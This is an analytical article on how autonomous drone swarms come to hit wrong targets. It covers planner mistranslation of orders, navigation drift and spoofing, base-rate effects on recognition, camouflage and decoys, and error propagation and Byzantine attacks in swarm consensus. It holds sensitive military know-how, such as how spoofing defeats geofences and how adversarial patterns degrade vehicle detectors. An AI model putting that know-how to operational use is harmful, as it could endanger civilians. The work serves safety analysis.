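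Some kinds of protected status have visible signs, such as a red cross or raised hands. Designers should write these in as exceptions, but not every protected target shows one. An ambulance has legal protection because of its medical work, and the red cross only makes that protection visible, so an ambulance with mud over its markings is still a wrong target. An enemy who learns of the exception can also paint crosses on tanks. Limiting the swarm to a small area and a short time may help more, since a person can check what is in the area before launch. How long that check stays valid depends on how quickly vehicles can enter the area.

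### From a spoken order to a list of tasks

A large language model, the type of program behind chatbots, could turn a commander's spoken or written order into a target description in seconds. Wood and colleagues describe existing decision-support systems that generate possible courses of action and rank them for a commander. They also describe Palantir's MetaConstellation, which combines data from satellites, radars and other sensors and, by the company's account, lets users question its recommendations in plain English. A person can ignore what these systems recommend, but if a language model writes a swarm's task list, the drones carry it out as an order.

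The commander might say, "Take out the armour in the wood, leave anything near the clinic alone, and stop if our recovery team gets there first." The model may choose the wrong wood if the map shows two. It may turn "near" into 50 metres when the commander meant 500. Or it may drop the last condition because the drones have no command for it. Each error still produces a properly formed mission that the drones can fly, so a program that checks only format, battery life and airspace will accept it.

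If a developer measures such a planner's reliability by the share of orders it turns into valid missions, all three mistakes count as successes. A useful error rate would compare the tasks with what the commander meant and separately count errors that change what the swarm may attack. A planner that often chooses an inefficient route may be safer than one that occasionally fails to exclude a clinic from attack.

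Translation between human languages causes a similar difficulty earlier in the process. In the Airwars story, a program translates an intercepted text message as "launching soon", which triggers an emergency procedure. The analyst doesn't speak the dialect, and the duty translator is unavailable. Airwars claims that language models cannot account for nuances of dialect, but this is too broad a claim about the best current models. Even if the program were right 99 times in 100, though, the analyst would struggle to spot the bad translation, because it would be as fluent as the others.

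An obvious safeguard is to show the commander the finished plan before launch. This works if the display comes directly from the coordinates and target classes that the drones will receive. If the model instead summarizes its conversation with the commander, it may repeat the original order, including the condition it left out of the task list. The check would then be circular, like the one in Belgrade, and the commander would approve a plan the drones don't have.

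### Drift, false signals and bad matches

A drone with a correct order can still soon stray to the wrong place if it has lost satellite positioning and is estimating its position by adding up its own movements. If its heading is off by two degrees, it will be about 350 metres to one side after ten kilometres (10,000 m × sin 2°), which is more than the distance between the embassy and the procurement agency.

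Errors in measuring acceleration grow even faster, because the software must add up the readings once to get speed and again to get distance. A constant error *a* produces a position error of ½*at*² after *t* seconds. If *a* is 0.01 metres per second squared, roughly a thousandth of the pull of gravity, the estimated position is off by 18 metres after one minute and 1.8 kilometres after ten. Designers therefore correct the estimate with other sensors, and the risk of striking the wrong place depends on how long a drone must fly without a correction.

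Jamming can force a drone to navigate this way by drowning out the satellite signals. In the spring of 2026, the Associated Press' *Ukrainian drone pilots turn a military exercise in Sweden* reported a series of drone incursions along Russia's border with NATO in the preceding months, some of them by Ukrainian drones that Russian jamming had sent off course. This is good evidence that interference can push drones across an international border, but the article doesn't report how often this happens, how far the drones strayed, which countries were involved or any damage. It also doesn't suggest that these drones were choosing their own targets. A drone with fixed coordinates that drifts over a border will usually crash or run out of fuel, whereas one that is searching for vehicles might find some there.

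Spoofing, which imitates satellite signals to give a drone a false position, is harder to notice than jamming because the receiver doesn't lose its signal. If the false signal places a drone 500 metres east of its route, the autopilot will steer 500 metres west to get back, and its log will show the drone on course. A geofence, the boundary outside which a drone may not attack, also fails if the drone checks it against the same false position. Drones in a swarm can detect some spoofing by measuring the distances between themselves by radio, because a simple spoofer tends to give every receiver in range the same position.

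Spoofing doesn't affect a drone that navigates by comparing the ground below with stored images. Tomahawk cruise missiles have long used an early version of this method, TWZ explains, and the modules that Ukrainian investigators found in Russian drones in Zaporizhzhia also held terrain images. But snow, a harvest or a month of shelling can change a landscape so much that the correct place no longer matches the stored image, while a similar crossroads two kilometres away does. TWZ describes missiles that abort the attack if the match isn't good enough, but a drone whose software always accepts the best available match would keep navigating as if the wrong crossroads were the right one.

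### More drones with the same mistake

Adding drones reduces errors that vary from drone to drone. If four scouts each misplace a vehicle by about 40 metres, independently, the average of their reports will typically be 20 metres off (40/√4). But if they all use a map that is shifted 300 metres to the east, the average will stay about 300 metres off however many scouts there are. Their reports will also agree closely, which could make the swarm's estimate look reliable.

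Adding attack drones that carry the same wrong target file does not reveal the mistake, and it makes the destruction of the target more certain, whether it is a tank or a school. Checking the target file against a phone book could have prevented the strike on the embassy in Belgrade, and the analyst's note could have been used to prevent the one on the school in Minab, because both sources were independent of the file.

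## Recognition errors, rare targets and decoys

Even with a sound order and an accurate map, a swarm has to tell its targets from everything else on the ground. Its recognition software will sometimes make mistakes, and the share of strikes that hit the wrong thing depends on both how good the software is and how many other vehicles are around.

### From an image to a score

The software receives an image as a grid of numbers. It usually shrinks the image first, often to 640 by 640 pixels, because a small onboard computer has to process several images a second. If the image spans 400 metres of ground, each remaining pixel covers about 60 centimetres, and a seven-metre tank is only eleven pixels long. A neural network, a program whose internal settings come from training on labelled images, then processes the numbers and produces boxes with a score for each class.

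Many programs convert these scores into percentages that must add up to 100. Suppose an image of a combine harvester gets raw scores of 4 for tank, 2 for personnel carrier and 1 for truck. The standard conversion raises 2.718 to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives about 84 per cent for tank, 11 for carrier and 4 for truck. The 84 per cent means only that "tank" fits the image better than the other two labels do. Programs that score each class separately can give all three labels a low score, but they don't do so reliably.

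Engineers call a score calibrated if it matches how often the software is right. For example, 84 per cent of the objects with a score of 84 per cent should be what the label says. Engineers can adjust the scores to achieve this on a set of test images, but the adjustment may not hold in a place with different vehicles or weather.

The drone attacks only if the score passes the threshold. In research for the US Air Force, Kish, Jacques and Pachter examined the effects of choosing different thresholds (*Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, 2005). They assumed a sensor of a certain quality and a curve linking the share of targets it recognises to the share of look-alikes it mistakes for targets. At one point on their curve, the sensor recognises 72 per cent of targets and mistakes 2.5 per cent of look-alikes. When it recognises 90 per cent of targets,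 it mistakes 8 per cent of look-alikes, and at 99 per cent it mistakes half of them. A better sensor would mistake fewer look-alikes while recognising the same share of targets, but someone would still have to choose the threshold.

TWZ suggests that an army in a desperate war might set a low threshold to make as many attacks as possible, while one under pressure to protect civilians might set a very high one. The same drone could therefore have very different error rates in two armies.

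### Rare targets

Suppose the scouts film 1,000 vehicles in a district, and 10 of them are targets. The software recognises 90 per cent of targets and mistakes 2 per cent of the other vehicles for targets. It correctly identifies 9 targets, but it also identifies about 20 of the 990 other vehicles as targets. Only 9 of its roughly 29 identifications, or 31 per cent, are right.

The manufacturer could truthfully advertise much better results. In a test with 500 targets and 500 other vehicles, the same software would make 450 correct declarations and 10 wrong ones, so 98 per cent of its declarations would be right. The share is lower in the district because ordinary vehicles there outnumber targets 99 to 1.

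Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the general relation:

P(target, given a declaration) = P(declaration, given a target) × P(target) / P(declaration)

If 1% of objects are targets, and the system declares 90% of targets and 2% of other objects to be targets, the chance that an object is a target and is declared one is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. The chance that it is something else and is declared a target is 0.02 × 0.99 = 0.0198. The total chance of a declaration is therefore 0.0288, and the probability that a declared object is actually a target is 0.009/0.0288, or about 0.31.

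Finding more of the targets would hardly help. Even if the software found all ten, only 34 per cent of its declarations would be right. Halving the false-alarm rate to 1 per cent instead would raise that share to 48 per cent. For nine in ten declarations to be right, the software could mistake only about one ordinary vehicle in a thousand for a target.

The other remedy is to send the swarm where targets are common. If six of the ten vehicles in the commander's wood were enemy tanks and carriers, the same software would be right in about 99 per cent of its declarations. But if those six had driven away, every declaration would be wrong, however high the score.

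The 2 per cent is also an average over many kinds of vehicle. One program might misidentify an occasional car at random, while another might recognise every car but misidentify every harvester. The two could have the same error rate in a district with few harvesters, but the second would be far more dangerous during the harvest.

### A munition that attacks the first match

A drone that destroys itself on impact can attack only once, so if it strikes a false target first, it cannot strike the real one. *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis* (Jacques, 2002) derives how often this happens. In the model, one target lies at a random point in an area *A*, and the munition sweeps the area once and attacks the first thing it declares to be a target. The chance that it recognises the real target on reaching it is *p*. The average number of false declarations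 per square kilometre is *e*, which is the density of look-alikes multiplied by the chance of mistaking each one. If the area held fifty tractors and trucks, each with a 2 per cent chance of being mistaken for a target, there would be one false declaration on average, so *eA* would be 1.

If false declarations occur at random, the chance of searching the first *a* square kilometres without one is exp(−*ea*), where exp is the exponential function. The target is equally likely to be anywhere, so the chance of reaching it before any false declaration is the average of exp(−*ea*) over the whole sweep, from *a* = 0 to *a* = *A*. That average is (1 − exp(−*eA*))/(*eA*), and the munition must then also recognise the target:

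P(right target attacked) = *p*(1 − exp(−*eA*))/(*eA*)

The munition attacks nothing if it makes no false declaration anywhere and also misses the target, which has a probability of (1 − *p*)exp(−*eA*). In every other case it attacks the wrong thing. Kish and colleagues reach the same formulas. With *p* = 0.9, they give these results:

| False declarations expected in the area (*eA*) | Right target | Wrong target | No attack |
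|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 86% | 5% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 23% | 6% |
| 1 | 57% | 39% | 4% |
| 2 | 39% | 60% | 1% |
| 5 | 18% | 82% | under 1% |

When *eA* is 1, even perfect recognition of the target would raise the chance of a right attack only from 57 to 63 per cent. Halving the false declarations would raise it to 71 per cent and cut the chance of a wrong attack from 39 to 23 per cent. Halving the search area would have the same effect, as long as the target is still inside the smaller area. If *eA* is 1 and the target has left the search area, the munition has a 63 per cent chance of attacking something else.

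Jacques reported that earlier analyses had found that the rate of false attacks was the most critical factor in the success of these weapons. He also stressed that the rate depends on the target and the terrain. A munition looking for a missile launcher in a desert will make far fewer false declarations than one looking for a command van around a highway intersection. A manufacturer therefore cannot give an error rate for a drone without also describing where it will fly and what it will look for.

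A stricter threshold can prevent many wrong attacks with only a modest loss of right ones. In an example by Kish and colleagues with one target among an average of 25 look-alikes, the threshold that produced the most right attacks gave 53.5 per cent right attacks and 31.8 per cent wrong ones. Limiting wrong attacks to 20 per cent reduced right ones only to 48.3 per cent, because most of the avoided mistakes became flights with no attack. With about five targets among 50 look-alikes, the same sensor could achieve 79 per cent right attacks and 16 per cent wrong ones.

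They also let the threshold change during the flight. Without a limit on wrong attacks, the best strategy was to lower the threshold as time ran out, until the munition accepted anything, a tactic they called "go for broke". The calculation counted only right attacks, so a munition near the end of its flight lost nothing by diving at a doubtful object. With the numbers they chose, changing the threshold in flight improved the chance of a right attack by at most 3.4 per cent, which seems too small a gain to justify a weapon that becomes more likely to attack the wrong object as its flight goes on. A designer can prevent this by setting an explicit limit on wrong attacks.

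Such a limit works badly if the search area is too large. In another example, intelligence gave the target's approximate position, and the munition spiralled outward to ten times the typical error in that position. With a fixed threshold, keeping wrong attacks to 20 per cent left less than a 6 per cent chance of attacking the target. Switching the sensor off beyond a certain distance gave much better results, because the outer part of the search added many look-alikes but hardly any chance of finding the target.

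The model simplifies the battlefield. Real look-alikes cluster in farmyards and car parks, and a swarm can send a second drone to check a report before any drone attacks. The table is only an illustration, since the value of *e* for the drones now in use isn't public.

### New places, bad weather and camouflage

Both *p* and *e* change when a drone flies somewhere unfamiliar. Researchers usually measure the change using mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 100 for how well software finds objects, labels them correctly and draws accurate boxes around them. The score combines results across many thresholds, so a score of 60 doesn't mean that 60 per cent of declarations are right.

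Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, trained software to find vehicles in infrared images taken by drones (*RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*). The software scored 63.3 on test images from the three collections used in training, 50.8 on a similar collection not used in training, and 25.6 on another new collection, taken by drones flying at only 5 to 20 metres. Unfamiliarity explains much of the gap, because the score on the low-flying collection rose to 52.3 when the researchers added real infrared images from the two new collections to the training. The low-flying collection may also be harder.

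Ordinary differences between places can make vehicle-detection software less accurate. Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, attribute this to changes in road networks, vehicle types, lighting and camera angle, among other things. Adapting the software to the new place improved its results by 4 to 23 per cent over training on the old place alone. An army can only do this if it has images of the new place before the attack.

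Camouflage had a large effect in another TNO experiment. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained software on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage. Its detection score, mean average precision (mAP), fell from 86.6 to 56.8 on seven of the types when the vehicles were covered with foliage, nets or special camouflage materials. The photographs were mostly close-ups from the ground, so the vehicles were easy to find, but similar types were hard to tell apart. The types included the Russian T-90 and the American M1A2, and a swarm that confused those two could attack its own side. The mAP score doesn't show how often the software confused them. The software had only 24 training photographs of each type, so it was probably weaker than what a well-supplied army would use.

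Rain and snow can impair recognition software more than a large obstacle does. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations with software that identified 81 per cent of military vehicles in clear images. Its accuracy fell by 22 percentage points when wide bars covered about 80 per cent of the picture, and by 60 points when streaks of artificial rain covered the same share. Whole wheels and turrets remain visible between the bars, whereas rain breaks up every part of the vehicle.

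Extra training on clear images raised the accuracy of another program in the same study from 55.6 to 88.0 per cent in clear conditions, but it helped little in bad weather. Judging by the published figures, the program's average accuracy across all levels of artificial snow, from none to complete cover, rose only from about 30 to 32 per cent. A buyer who saw only the results for clear images would greatly overestimate the improvement.

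These experiments don't measure battle damage separately. A tank that has lost its turret might look like one partly hidden by a bar, since much of its outline remains, but fire also changes its colour and texture.

Ready-made detection software performs badly on images taken from the air. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of detector on military footage from France and Norway that no public model could have trained on. The detectors only had to find people and vehicles, not identify their type. The best overall score was 29.3, on a lenient version of the measure. On a stricter version, no detector reached 10 for objects smaller than 32 by 32 pixels seen from the air, and the eleven-pixel tank is well below that size. Some of the low scores came from detectors drawing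 boxes that left out a tank's gun barrel, an error that hardly matters in an attack. The researchers concluded that military training images are still essential, so the results are mainly a reason not to fit a downloaded civilian program to a weapon.

An average can also hide poor accuracy on some footage. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) used a general-purpose program to classify 289 images of vehicles from three public videos from Ukraine. The program was right 81 per cent of the time on one video, 88 per cent on another and 45 per cent on the third. The researchers attribute the differences to video quality.

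A lower score in fog or a new country does not necessarily mean more wrong strikes, because the software may be missing targets. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, a detector trained on one set of road images and tested on another erred mostly by missing objects. But according to *Teaching in adverse scenes* (2025), dense fog seen from a high-flying drone blurs targets and makes background structures easier to confuse with them, which leads to false detections. Misses can also cause wrong strikes indirectly, if a commander lowers the threshold so that the drones start finding targets again.

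### Confidence that stays high

A drone's confidence score often stays high when it sees something unfamiliar. If the score dropped each time, the drone could avoid many mistakes. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, trained software on some members of a category and tested it on others, as one might teach it "vehicle" with cars and aeroplanes and then show it a ship. On most of their sets of everyday images, accuracy fell by 29 to 40 percentage points, but average confidence fell by only 7 to 16. In one test with 26 categories of man-made object, accuracy fell from 84 to 45 per cent, while confidence fell from 88 to 72 per cent.

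Suppose a drone's developers add a "civilian vehicle" class and train the software on cars, vans and buses. A combine harvester belongs in that class but looks like none of the examples, so the software may label it an armoured vehicle with a high score. Training on more varied examples would probably help. Accuracy fell by only 7 to 13 points on a collection of thousands of plant and animal species, where the training covered each category much more thoroughly.

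When Su and colleagues degraded familiar images until the software lost as much accuracy as it had on unfamiliar objects, its confidence fell by 17 points on average, compared with 10 for the unfamiliar objects. A high confidence threshold may therefore prevent an attack in thick fog but allow one on an unfamiliar harvester in bright sunlight. These figures come from everyday images and may be quite different for military drones. Radar software also tends to be overconfident when echoes differ from those in training, according to *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026). An army that estimated its error rate from its drones' average confidence score would then get a figure that was too low.

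The available corrections are only partial. Su and colleagues adjusted the confidence scores using familiar objects, which narrowed but did not close the gap between confidence and accuracy on unfamiliar ones. Separate scores designed to flag unfamiliar images flagged these objects only weakly. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that in fog, an adjustment can make confidence better reflect accuracy while the software still locates objects less accurately. The review adds that thresholds chosen on familiar images cannot guarantee a particular miss rate in new conditions.

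### Decoys and deceptive patterns

An enemy can deliberately make recognition harder by using decoys, which are dummies that draw attacks. It can also use deceptive patterns, which are coverings that exploit weaknesses in recognition software, often to hide a real vehicle.

In the search model, decoys raise the number of false declarations. If they increase *eA* from 0.5 to 2, the chance of attacking the right target falls from 71 to 39 per cent. Most of the wrong attacks would then only waste a warhead on a dummy, but a decoy beside an occupied house would endanger the people inside. Hiding the real target also leads to wrong attacks, because the munition searches for longer and may attack something else. With *eA* at 1, lowering *p* from 0.9 to 0.4 raises the chance of a wrong attack from 39 to 53 per cent.

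Deceptive patterns can be very effective in edited photographs. In *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026), researchers pasted patterned vehicles into new backgrounds, including rainy, foggy and winter scenes. A common detector's score fell from 99.5 on unpatterned vehicles to 38.2. This shows that the patterns didn't depend on one background. But the researchers didn't paint a real vehicle or film one from a drone at changing heights and angles. Much of a pattern could also disappear when the vehicle is only a few pixels long, so the experiment is weak evidence about what would happen in flight.

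Training a recognition system on images of camouflage gives it some protection against ordinary camouflage. Stein and colleagues used an image generator to add artificial foliage and nets to their training photographs, which raised the score on vehicles with real camouflage from 56.8 to 69.9, still well short of the 86.6 without camouflage. Adding crude black bars to the photographs instead raised it to 62.6. But the generator imitated one specialised military covering poorly, and training on those images may have made recognition of it slightly worse. Recognition improved only after the researchers gave the generator 14 real examples. Training on known camouflage may therefore do little against a new kind.

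Adding an infrared camera can help because it detects heat and can reveal a vehicle that blends into the background in visible light. It can also expose a dummy that lacks a warm engine. But a tank parked all night may be as cold as the dummy, so a rule to ignore cold vehicles would also exclude the real tank.

### Two missiles that hit the wrong ship

Missiles that searched for their own targets made similar mistakes long before drones carried neural networks. On 25 May 1982, during the Falklands War, Argentine pilots fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at a group of British ships, apparently hoping to hit an aircraft carrier. By the usual account, the warships launched chaff, clouds of metallic strips that reflect radar, and the chaff drew the missiles away. The missiles then locked on to the *Atlantic Conveyor*, a merchant ship carrying helicopters and supplies for the British forces,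 and twelve men died.

Argentina was entitled to attack the *Atlantic Conveyor* because of its cargo, so the ship was a wrong target only in the sense that the pilots had meant to hit a different one. The decoys protected the ships that used them, but a missile that passes through a cloud of chaff keeps flying and searching for a target, and the *Atlantic Conveyor* had no chaff. Likewise, a drone that correctly rejects a dummy tank will continue to the next object that resembles a target, which may be a civilian vehicle such as a tractor.

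In December 1988, a US Navy jet fired a Harpoon missile at a target vessel during an exercise near Hawaii. The missile instead locked on to the Indian merchant ship *Jagvivek*, which had strayed into the range. It had only a dummy warhead, but the impact killed a crew member. The navy had issued a warning to shipping, but the *Jagvivek* had reportedly left port before the warning arrived.

The Harpoon's radar correctly detected the *Jagvivek* as a ship. The planners had relied on the range being empty apart from the target, so the missile did not need to tell one ship from another. A swarm with a short list of target types relies on a similar assumption about everything not on the list. Modern cameras and software can distinguish far more than the radar of a 1980s missile, but that helps only if someone has trained the software to recognize what else might be in the area.

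### Machines and tired soldiers

People also misidentify targets. TWZ accepts that autonomous drones could make "horrific errors" but says human operators may be even less reliable, though it offers no data. The idea is plausible because software doesn't get frightened or sleepy, and a tired soldier may mistake a shadow for a tank. But people may be better at using context. For example, a soldier who has never seen a particular harvester can still identify it as farm machinery by noticing that it is cutting wheat.

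A comparison between the software and a soldier has to count both missed targets and vehicles wrongly identified as targets. A tired soldier examining the same 1,000 vehicles might find only 7 of the 10 targets, where the software finds 9, and mistake 1 per cent of the other vehicles for targets. The soldier would then wrongly pick about 10 vehicles, compared with the software's 20. An army that counted only the targets found would rate the software higher, although the people in the other 990 vehicles would be safer with the soldier.

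The flight tests that Jacques describes could provide much of the missing evidence. In these tests, an aircraft carries the munition's sensor over real terrain without releasing a weapon, and the software records what it would have attacked. Drone pilots, some rested and others at the end of a long shift, could watch the same video with as little time to decide as they would have in combat. Observers on the ground would record what each vehicle was. Researchers could then adjust the software's threshold until it found the same share of targets as the pilots, and compare how many wrong vehicles the software and the pilots had chosen.

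The flights would have to include farms, main roads and vehicles new to the software, with targets as rare as they are on real missions. A test range with only ten tanks would produce almost no false alarms, because there would be almost nothing to mistake for a target. The researchers would also need to count how many vehicles a pilot and a swarm each examine in a day. If the software made half as many mistakes per vehicle as a pilot but the swarm examined ten times as many vehicles, the swarm would pick five times as many wrong targets.

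## How one drone's mistake becomes the swarm's

If a scout drone mistakes a combine harvester for a tank and shares its report, the other drones may accept the mistake or correct it. Sharing can make wrong strikes rarer or more common, depending on how the software combines the reports and how often the drones make the same mistakes.

Engineers often call swarms fault tolerant because other robots can take over from a broken one. *A blockchain-based information market to incentivise cooperation in swarms of self-interested robots* limits this claim to failures that don't influence the other robots. If a scout crashes, another can search its strip, but a scout that keeps flying and reports tanks that aren't there can mislead every drone that uses its reports.

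### From a sighting to an assigned drone

The software on each scout links successive sightings of what seems to be one object into a track, a running estimate of where the object is and how it is moving. The scouts then have to merge their tracks. *Consensus-based joint target tracking and sensor localization* (2017) describes a method in which each sensor updates its estimate from its own measurements and then exchanges data only with its neighbours. Over repeated exchanges, information spreads through the network and the estimates converge. Merging tracks this way needs no central computer, so an enemy can't stop it by destroying one machine.

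Each track also needs a label, and *Enhanced Multi-Target Tracking in Dynamic Environments* (2024) describes two ways labels go wrong. Scouts that detect different vehicles at the same moment may give them the same label. Designers can prevent this by including the scout's identity in the label. The network may also put two labels on one vehicle. If the commander's swarm sends three drones to each target, it would send six of its eight attack drones to a harvester listed twice.

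The coordination software then assigns drones to the tracks, often by a kind of auction. In *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems*, Clark, Mudrik and colleagues (2026) simulated a simple version in which drones pursue targets that scatter from one point. The program assigns the nearest drone to the farthest target, then works through the other targets in order of priority. In other auctions, each drone submits a bid, such as its flying time to the target, and the lowest bid wins. None of these rules checks whether a listed target is real. Under the farthest-first rule, a false track well away from all the real ones would even get a drone first. Clark and colleagues judged this scenario by how long the drones took to reach every target, which doesn't show whether the targets were the right ones.

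### The same report counted twice

In the district where 1 per cent of vehicles are targets, a vehicle that the software has declared a target once has a 31 per cent chance of being one. Each further independent declaration multiplies the odds by 45, because the software declares 90 per cent of targets to be targets, but also 2 per cent of other vehicles. A second declaration raises the probability to 95 per cent and a third to 99.9 per cent.

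Now suppose that only scout A has seen the harvester. A sends its report to B, B passes it to C, and C sends it back to A. If A's software treats the returning report as new evidence, the probability rises from 31 to 95 per cent, although no drone has looked at the harvester again. A swarm with an attack threshold of 90 per cent would strike. Engineers call this double counting, rumour propagation or "data incest". According to *Distributed Consistent Multi-Robot Semantic Localization and Mapping* (2020), the resulting overconfidence is a key problem when several robots classify objects together.

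To merge two estimates correctly, the software has to divide out whatever they have in common, as *Rumor-robust Decentralized Gaussian Process Learning, Fusion, and Planning* (2020) explains. Up to a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one, the rule is:

P(*x*, given all data) = P(*x*, given A's data) × P(*x*, given B's data) / P(*x*, given the data both hold)

Here *x* is the state of the object, such as its position or class. If B knows only what A told it, all three terms on the right are the same, and the result is A's original 31 per cent. But tracking which information two drones have in common usually takes a lot of computing.

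One remedy is to store each robot's evidence separately, so that a receiver can discard what it already has. *Distributed Consistent Multi-Robot Semantic Localization and Mapping* takes this approach, which requires each robot to hold and transmit a stack of information about the others.

Another common remedy is covariance intersection, which *Exploiting Structure for Optimal Multi-Agent Bayesian Decentralized Estimation* (Funk, Dagan and colleagues, 2023) describes as a weighted average of the estimates. The weights add up to one, so repeating a report changes nothing. But real confirmation also counts for less. If two scouts independently locate a vehicle with a typical error of 20 metres each, ordinary merging reduces the error to 14 metres, while covariance intersection still gives 20. Funk and colleagues recover some of the lost precision by using what the designers know about which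 errors are independent.

Errors can also spread when no message returns to its sender. Drones without satellite navigation can estimate their positions by measuring their distances from one another. *Localization-Uncertainty-Aware UAV Swarm Search for GNSS-Denied Maritime Surveillance* (2026) points out that drones relying on the same reference points will have related errors. If a reference drone is 300 metres from its logged position, several scouts using it may misplace a vehicle in the same direction and appear to confirm one another.

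A careless merging rule can spread a mistake even without any repetition. *Enhanced Multi-Target Tracking in Dynamic Environments* describes a method in which one high probability from any sensor makes the merged probability high. This makes sense if each scout sees different ground, but when scouts look at the same object, each extra scout makes a false target more likely. If four scouts look at the same harvester, and each independently has a 2 per cent chance of mistaking it for a tank, the chance that at least one does is about 8 per cent.

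### Five scouts take a vote

Majority voting uses extra scouts better. Suppose five scouts examine a vehicle and each is wrong 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The majority is wrong only if at least three of them are. There are ten ways to choose three scouts from five, five ways to choose four and one way to choose all five, so the probability is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086

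or about 0.9 per cent. Voting has made a mistake less than a tenth as likely.

The French mathematician Condorcet published the general result for human voters in 1785. His jury theorem says that if each voter is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, the chance that the majority is right approaches 100 per cent as the number of voters grows. If each voter is instead wrong more than half the time, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. If each scout misidentified a particular model of harvester 60 per cent of the time, a majority of five would misidentify it 68 per cent of the time, even if the scouts did very well on vehicles in general.

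Scouts that run the same software can easily violate the independence condition. Suppose each scout is still wrong 10 per cent of the time, but a shared flaw makes all five wrong at once in 5 per cent of cases. In the other 95 per cent, each scout errs independently about 5.3 per cent of the time, which keeps its overall error rate at 10 per cent, and the majority is wrong in 0.13 per cent of those cases. Overall, the majority is wrong with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0013, or 5.1 per cent, about six times the figure for independent errors.

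Adding scouts barely helps if they share the flaw. With eleven, the majority would be wrong 0.03 per cent of the time if the errors were independent, but still 5 per cent of the time with the shared flaw. Requiring all five scouts to agree doesn't help enough either. All five would be wrong together only once in 100,000 times if their errors were independent, but still once in twenty with the shared flaw. Testing one scout at a time couldn't show whether the errors are independent, because each scout is wrong 10 per cent of the time in both cases.

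### Swarms that decide by copying

Very simple robots may not be able to collect and count votes. They can instead adjust their opinions to those of their neighbours until most of them agree. *Bio-inspired decision making in robot swarms under biases* (Zakir, Carletti and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of doing this, using mathematical models, simulations and 24 experiments with 50 small physical robots. The robots had to choose the better of two options, represented by coloured floor tiles.

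In the first method, a robot copies the opinion of a random neighbour. The second, cross-inhibition, is modelled on honeybees choosing a nest. A robot that receives a conflicting opinion first becomes undecided, and only undecided robots adopt a neighbour's opinion. The researchers then let some updates come from sources other than the group's actual opinions, so in the physical experiments a robot sometimes adopted the colour of the tile beneath it. In the models, stubborn robots and messages altered by an attacker are mathematically equivalent.

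When the worse option was 92 per cent as good as the better one, direct copying produced a stable majority for the better option only if at most about 5 per cent of updates came from outside sources. Above that level, the swarm stayed split. Cross-inhibition still produced a clear majority when about 17 per cent of updates came from outside sources, or 40 per cent in another version. It was also faster, and its speed hardly changed with the size of the swarm. But it sometimes settled on the worse option, though less often in larger swarms.

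Zakir and colleagues count a split swarm as a failure, which is reasonable for robots that have to choose a place to work. In an armed swarm, a split over whether a vehicle is a tank could prevent a wrong strike if the drones hold their fire until they agree. A fast, united decision for the wrong option would be much worse, so an army that chose a decision method for its speed and unity could make its swarm more dangerous.

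### Faulty and hostile members

Engineers call a robot "Byzantine" if it misleads the others, either because it is faulty or because an enemy controls it. In *Securing Cooperative Sensing in UAV Swarms Against Conformity-Driven Byzantine Attacks*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 500 drones that had to decide whether a target was present. Each drone misread its own sensor 10 per cent of the time and tended to imitate its ten neighbours. In one test, a third of the drones were hostile and reversed their reports 80 per cent of the time.

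Within about two rounds of messages, more than half of the normal drones were reporting the wrong answer. A computer that took a majority vote was then wrong more than 99 per cent of the time. Two methods that gave more weight to drones with good records did no better, because they judged each drone by how often it agreed with the swarm's decision, and so penalised the drones that were right once that decision was wrong.

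This result holds only under some conditions. When the hostile drones reversed only 30 per cent of their reports, all the methods were right more than 99 per cent of the time. Even with no hostile drones, the imitation rule eventually led half of the drones to report the opposite of what they had sensed, and a majority vote became little better than chance. Ren and colleagues say that their findings don't cover swarms that merge reports by unbiased averaging.

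The proposed defence predicts how many normal drones have been misled and corrects for it. In the strong attacks, it was right at least 99.9 per cent of the time without extra rounds of messages. But it needs estimates of how many drones are hostile and how often they reverse their reports. Errors of 20 per cent in these estimates had little effect, but an enemy could change tactics during the mission. The companion article, *Defending Consensus-Based Cooperative Sensing Against Conformity-Driven Byzantine Attacks* (2026), leaves that problem open.

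Other defences slow decisions down. In *Swarm Oracle*, Pacheco, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 12 small wheeled robots agree on the colour of one of three landmarks. Up to four robots attacked the process by naming the wrong landmarks, withholding reports or blocking the others' view. Each robot staked part of its reputation, held as digital tokens, on every report. The swarm waited to decide until the stakes reached two-thirds of the possible total, then went with the majority. An attacker with less than a third of the tokens cannot block a decision by staying silent or supply more than half of the votes.

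In 200 trials with the real robots, the swarm never accepted a false landmark. One or two attackers added less than 50 per cent to the decision time, but the delay rose sharply with three or four. In theory, the method can withstand at most four attackers out of 12, and with four, an ordinary fault in one other robot can decide the outcome. In 5 of 400 longer simulations with four attackers, the attackers ended up with more than 60 per cent of the tokens. In the other runs they gradually lost influence, and the average time to reach a decision fell from 6 minutes to 3.7. Drones would probably be faster than robots that had to roll up to each landmark, but they would also have to wait for most of the group to report.

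The one-third limit applies to mistaken robots as well as hostile ones. If a shared flaw made nine of the 12 robots misidentify a landmark in the same way, they could reach the two-thirds threshold by themselves. The system would then transfer tokens from the three correct robots to the nine mistaken ones.

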